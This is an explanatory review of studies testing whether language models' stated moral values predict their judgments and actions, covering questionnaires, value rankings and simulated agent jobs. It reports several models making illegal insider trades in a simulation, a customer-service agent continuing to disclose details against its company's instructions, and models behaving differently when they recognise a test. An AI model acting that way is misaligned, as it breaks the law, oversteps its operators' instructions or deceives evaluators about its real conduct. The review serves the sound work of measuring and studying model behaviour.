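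A model's rating of a decision's difficulty is also a poor guide to how firmly it will choose. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu tested four models in April 2025 on conflicts such as whether a company should spend money on worker safety or on reducing pollution. The models rated these conflicts as much harder than choices between a moral value and profit, yet chose with more certainty than people do. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since someone can find a decision hard and still be sure of it.

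### From general values to particular cases

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of whether a model's general values predict its judgments. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered two questionnaires about moral foundations, a small set of basic values that includes care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the abstract questionnaire, they rated how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, such as whether someone acted unfairly. In the concrete one, they rated how wrong specific acts are, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. The study counts a respondent as a hypocrite if it rates fairness as highly relevant but copying as not wrong at all.

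The researchers measured the connection with R², the share of the variation in the concrete judgments that the abstract answers account for. R² ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 in people, depending on which value was tested, and from 0.01 to 0.10 in the two models. With this many model runs, chance alone would produce an R² of about 0.03.

These figures don't show that the models are hypocritical, because each run of a model counted as one participant. People differ in their values, and R² measures how well differences in their principles predict differences in their judgments of specific cases. Runs of one model may differ only through random variation. A model that always rated fairness as very important and copying as very wrong, with slight random variation, would be coherent but still have an R² near zero.

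Within each questionnaire, GPT-4's answers about the same value tended to rise and fall together across runs, about as much as people's do. But GPT-4 wrote each set of answers as one list, so a few high numbers early in the list could have raised the later ones. The study shows that differences between runs didn't carry over from one questionnaire to the other, which is a narrower result than its title suggests.

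Later researchers avoided this problem by comparing different models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared 13 models' scores on a morality questionnaire with the advice they gave in dilemmas. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as weak to negative. However, a study of only 13 models could easily miss a true correlation of 0.5.

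*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared how 25 models rated general advice with what they recommended in 2,262 everyday scenarios. The advice consisted of reworded questionnaire statements on empathy, impulsiveness and two other traits, and each scenario tested the same tendency as one of the statements. The ratings predicted the recommendations poorly. For example, models often agreed that people should think before acting, then recommended the impulsive option. Some of these departures may be reasonable, since good general advice has exceptions and the researchers chose scenarios that posed real dilemmas.

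*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) reports more favourable results. Kirgis gave 21 models the concrete vignettes and found that the language of their explanations broadly matched their ratings. For instance, xAI's models used fewer words about care and fairness than models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But each explanation came straight after the rating in the same answer, so the results don't show that values a model endorses in one conversation will guide its judgments in another.

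### Can models put values in order?

A model's choices can follow a ranking of values only if they are transitive. For example, if a model rates laughing at an amputee as worse than copying in an exam, and copying as worse than mocking one's own employer to competitors, it should also rate laughing at the amputee as worse than mocking the employer.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on wrongs that violated seven different values. For each of the 21 pairs of values, the model had to say which wrong was worse. The researchers used six sets of examples, from severe to mild, and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it by asking repeatedly.

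| Pattern of choices | Sets that fit it |
| --- | --- |
| One ranking, with at least a 50% chance of following it on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, with at least a 90% chance of following it on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of several rankings | 13 of 60 |

The last row allows for a model that draws on different rankings at different times. Its choices must still satisfy conditions such as

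P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

If a model picks A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time.

Of the 60 sets, 36 fit a ranking, which is far more than chance would produce, though Wasson and colleagues stress the failures. If a model chose at random in every pair, only about 1 set in 416 would fit a ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one.

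Some of this order may come from the position of the options rather than from moral judgment. If the values always appeared in the same sequence, a model that always picked the first option would also produce a perfect ranking, and swapping the options would reverse it. In one of Grok's sets, swapping them moved physical harm from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. The ranking changed in 26 of the 30 comparisons between the two option orders, though two neighbouring values trading places was enough to count as a change.

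Averaging can hide this instability. If a model picks A with a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.2 in the other, the average of 0.55 looks like a mild preference for A. When the researchers averaged all 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to have a stable ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of them, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. People had rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than those of disloyalty in every set, so the averages may reflect the severity of the examples more than the values they represent.

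The models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might make their choices more consistent. The method also excluded Claude because it requires probabilities that Anthropic doesn't release.

### Giving a model something to do

Only two of the 69 studies that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed put models in interactive situations, so most of the evidence about how models act comes from newer work.

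A stated value can predict an action only if the action is itself predictable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* sets out four conditions that a model's actions must meet before anyone can say it follows a coherent policy:

- Rewording a situation doesn't change what the model does (verdict stability).
- As the stakes rise, its behaviour stays the same or shifts in one direction only (monotonicity).
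- It does nearly the same thing each time it meets the same situation (decisiveness).
- It takes an option that everyone affected prefers and every authority permits (Pareto viability).

In one of the study's three simulated jobs, a customer asks a financial company's agent how it handles personal data. The agent has instructions to give a link to the privacy policy rather than answer. The study measures decisiveness as 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs in which the agent answers, so a model that answers half the time scores 0 and one that answers 90 per cent of the time scores 0.64. Six of the nine models scored below 0.20, which makes their behaviour too inconsistent for any questionnaire to predict well what they will do next.

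Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 were much more predictable. Claude almost always answered the customer, while Kimi followed the company's instruction in 85 to 90 per cent of runs. But a predictable model does not necessarily make the right decision. Claude kept disclosing details even after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked for the link.

The study also reports results for an older simulation in which a model can make an illegal trade using inside information. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never made the trade. Mistral Small 3.2 made it in 59 to 76 per cent of runs, depending on the temperature setting. DeepSeek V3.1's rate rose from 5 per cent at a temperature of zero to 53 per cent at 0.6. All of these models would probably condemn insider trading on a questionnaire, so no one could have told from their answers which of them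 would do it.

Kocielnik and colleagues directly compared 11 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in four tasks. The questionnaire asked about the specific behaviour in each task, because broad personality traits predict little even in people. The researchers tested each model under 54 combinations of settings and prompts. The table shows the average correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour.

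| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting confidence honestly | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to others' opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the correlation for the first three tasks averaged 0.40, not far below the 0.47 typical between people's intentions and behaviour. In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a positive correlation overall. The last row is negative because models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers.

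The models' reports about giving in to others were fairly similar in the two arrangements, but their behaviour differed, probably because a model's questionnaire answers act as a cue for what it does next when they are still in the conversation. A researcher who gave a model the DIT and a task in one conversation would therefore probably overestimate the connection between its DIT answers and its behaviour.

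The gap also appears when researchers use a questionnaire designed for models rather than people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' answers to 300 new items about things they do, such as refusing harmless requests, with 2,500 samples of their writing. The answers matched the writing on only one of the five traits measured, wordiness.

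Most of these tasks still end in a written answer. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, and in one setting they had "free time" with web search and a command line. The choices concerned ordinary work, and all the models had similar preferences, such as for explaining concepts. The same design could test moral priorities. For instance, if a model ranks other people's welfare first, researchers could have it choose between a tedious task that helps someone and an easy one that doesn't. They would need to try several versions, because *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the size of the gap between what models say they prefer and what they choose depends on how researchers elicit each.

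### When a model recognises a test

Models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and researchers have found that some behave differently when they recognise a test. Models, like people, also tend to give questionnaire answers that make them look good, according to research cited by Kocielnik and colleagues. The DIT is especially easy to recognise because people with real problems rarely send a chatbot a dilemma followed by 12 considerations to rate and rank.

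Repeating the test doesn't show how a model acts in real cases. Suppose a model takes the principled option in 90 per cent of tests but only 60 per cent of real cases. A thousand tests would measure the 90 per cent rate very precisely without showing that the rate in real cases is lower.

Simulated jobs are less obviously tests, but a chemical leak that happens just when the lawyers are unavailable may still look like one. Researchers could give a model two versions of the same task, one with realistic records and one with clear signs of a test, and compare its behaviour. If its behaviour changed, they would know not to trust its questionnaire answers. If it didn't, the model might still have recognised both versions as tests.

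### Which human causes carry over?

Pressure affects models as well as people. A user may insist on a wrong answer, or a company may instruct its agent to withhold information, much as a senior doctor may expect a student to keep quiet. Models can also miss an issue, as some did when the stories included irrelevant details.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined both the internal activity and the moves of models navigating simple grid worlds. The models often represented the relevant information more reliably than they used it. The tasks weren't moral, but the result resembles Rest's distinction between seeing what matters and acting on it.

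Other human causes, such as fatigue on a night shift or fear of a bad reference from a consultant, don't apply to models. Training may have a similar effect, because a model that developers have rewarded for pleasing users or finishing tasks may put those goals ahead of a value it endorses. A model also often starts a new conversation with no record of the last one, so unlike a student, it may not remember that it argued for honesty a few hours earlier.

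The remedies therefore differ, in that a hospital might protect students who speak up, while a developer can add a check between a model's decision and its action. In an early example described by MINT Lab, Hendrycks and colleagues used a model's moral judgments to steer agents in text adventure games, which cut immoral actions by 39 per cent without hurting performance. Rakshit and colleagues got better results from checking and rewriting a model's final advice than from correcting its reasoning beforehand.

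### Many runs, few models

Conduct is much easier to measure in models than in people. Researchers can record the action itself instead of relying on lawsuits or supervisors' ratings, and they can change one fact and run the same situation again. Repetition also removes most of the random error. If a single act has a reliability of r, the average of k similar acts has a reliability of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

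A measure of cheating based on one opportunity might have a reliability of only 0.20, but averaging over 100 opportunities would raise it to 0.96. Nobody could stage 100 such opportunities for a medical student, while the study of three simulated jobs included 10,500 trials per model.

The results of those trials apply only to the situations tested. On a combined measure of the four conditions, where 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 in the chemical leak scenario and 0.21 in the financial company job scenario.

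There are also few models to compare. A study needs about 194 respondents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, which is typical between moral reasoning and conduct in people. The studies that compared models' questionnaire answers with their advice or behaviour had at most 25 models, many from the same few companies. If the correlation were as strong among models as it is in people, studies of this size would probably miss it.

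Researchers can test for this link in a single model by changing what it endorses and seeing whether its actions change as well. Kocielnik and colleagues tried something close to this by having each model play 30 different characters. The characters generally made a model's questionnaire answers more consistent from one conversation to the next, but they did not restore the link between those answers and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it.
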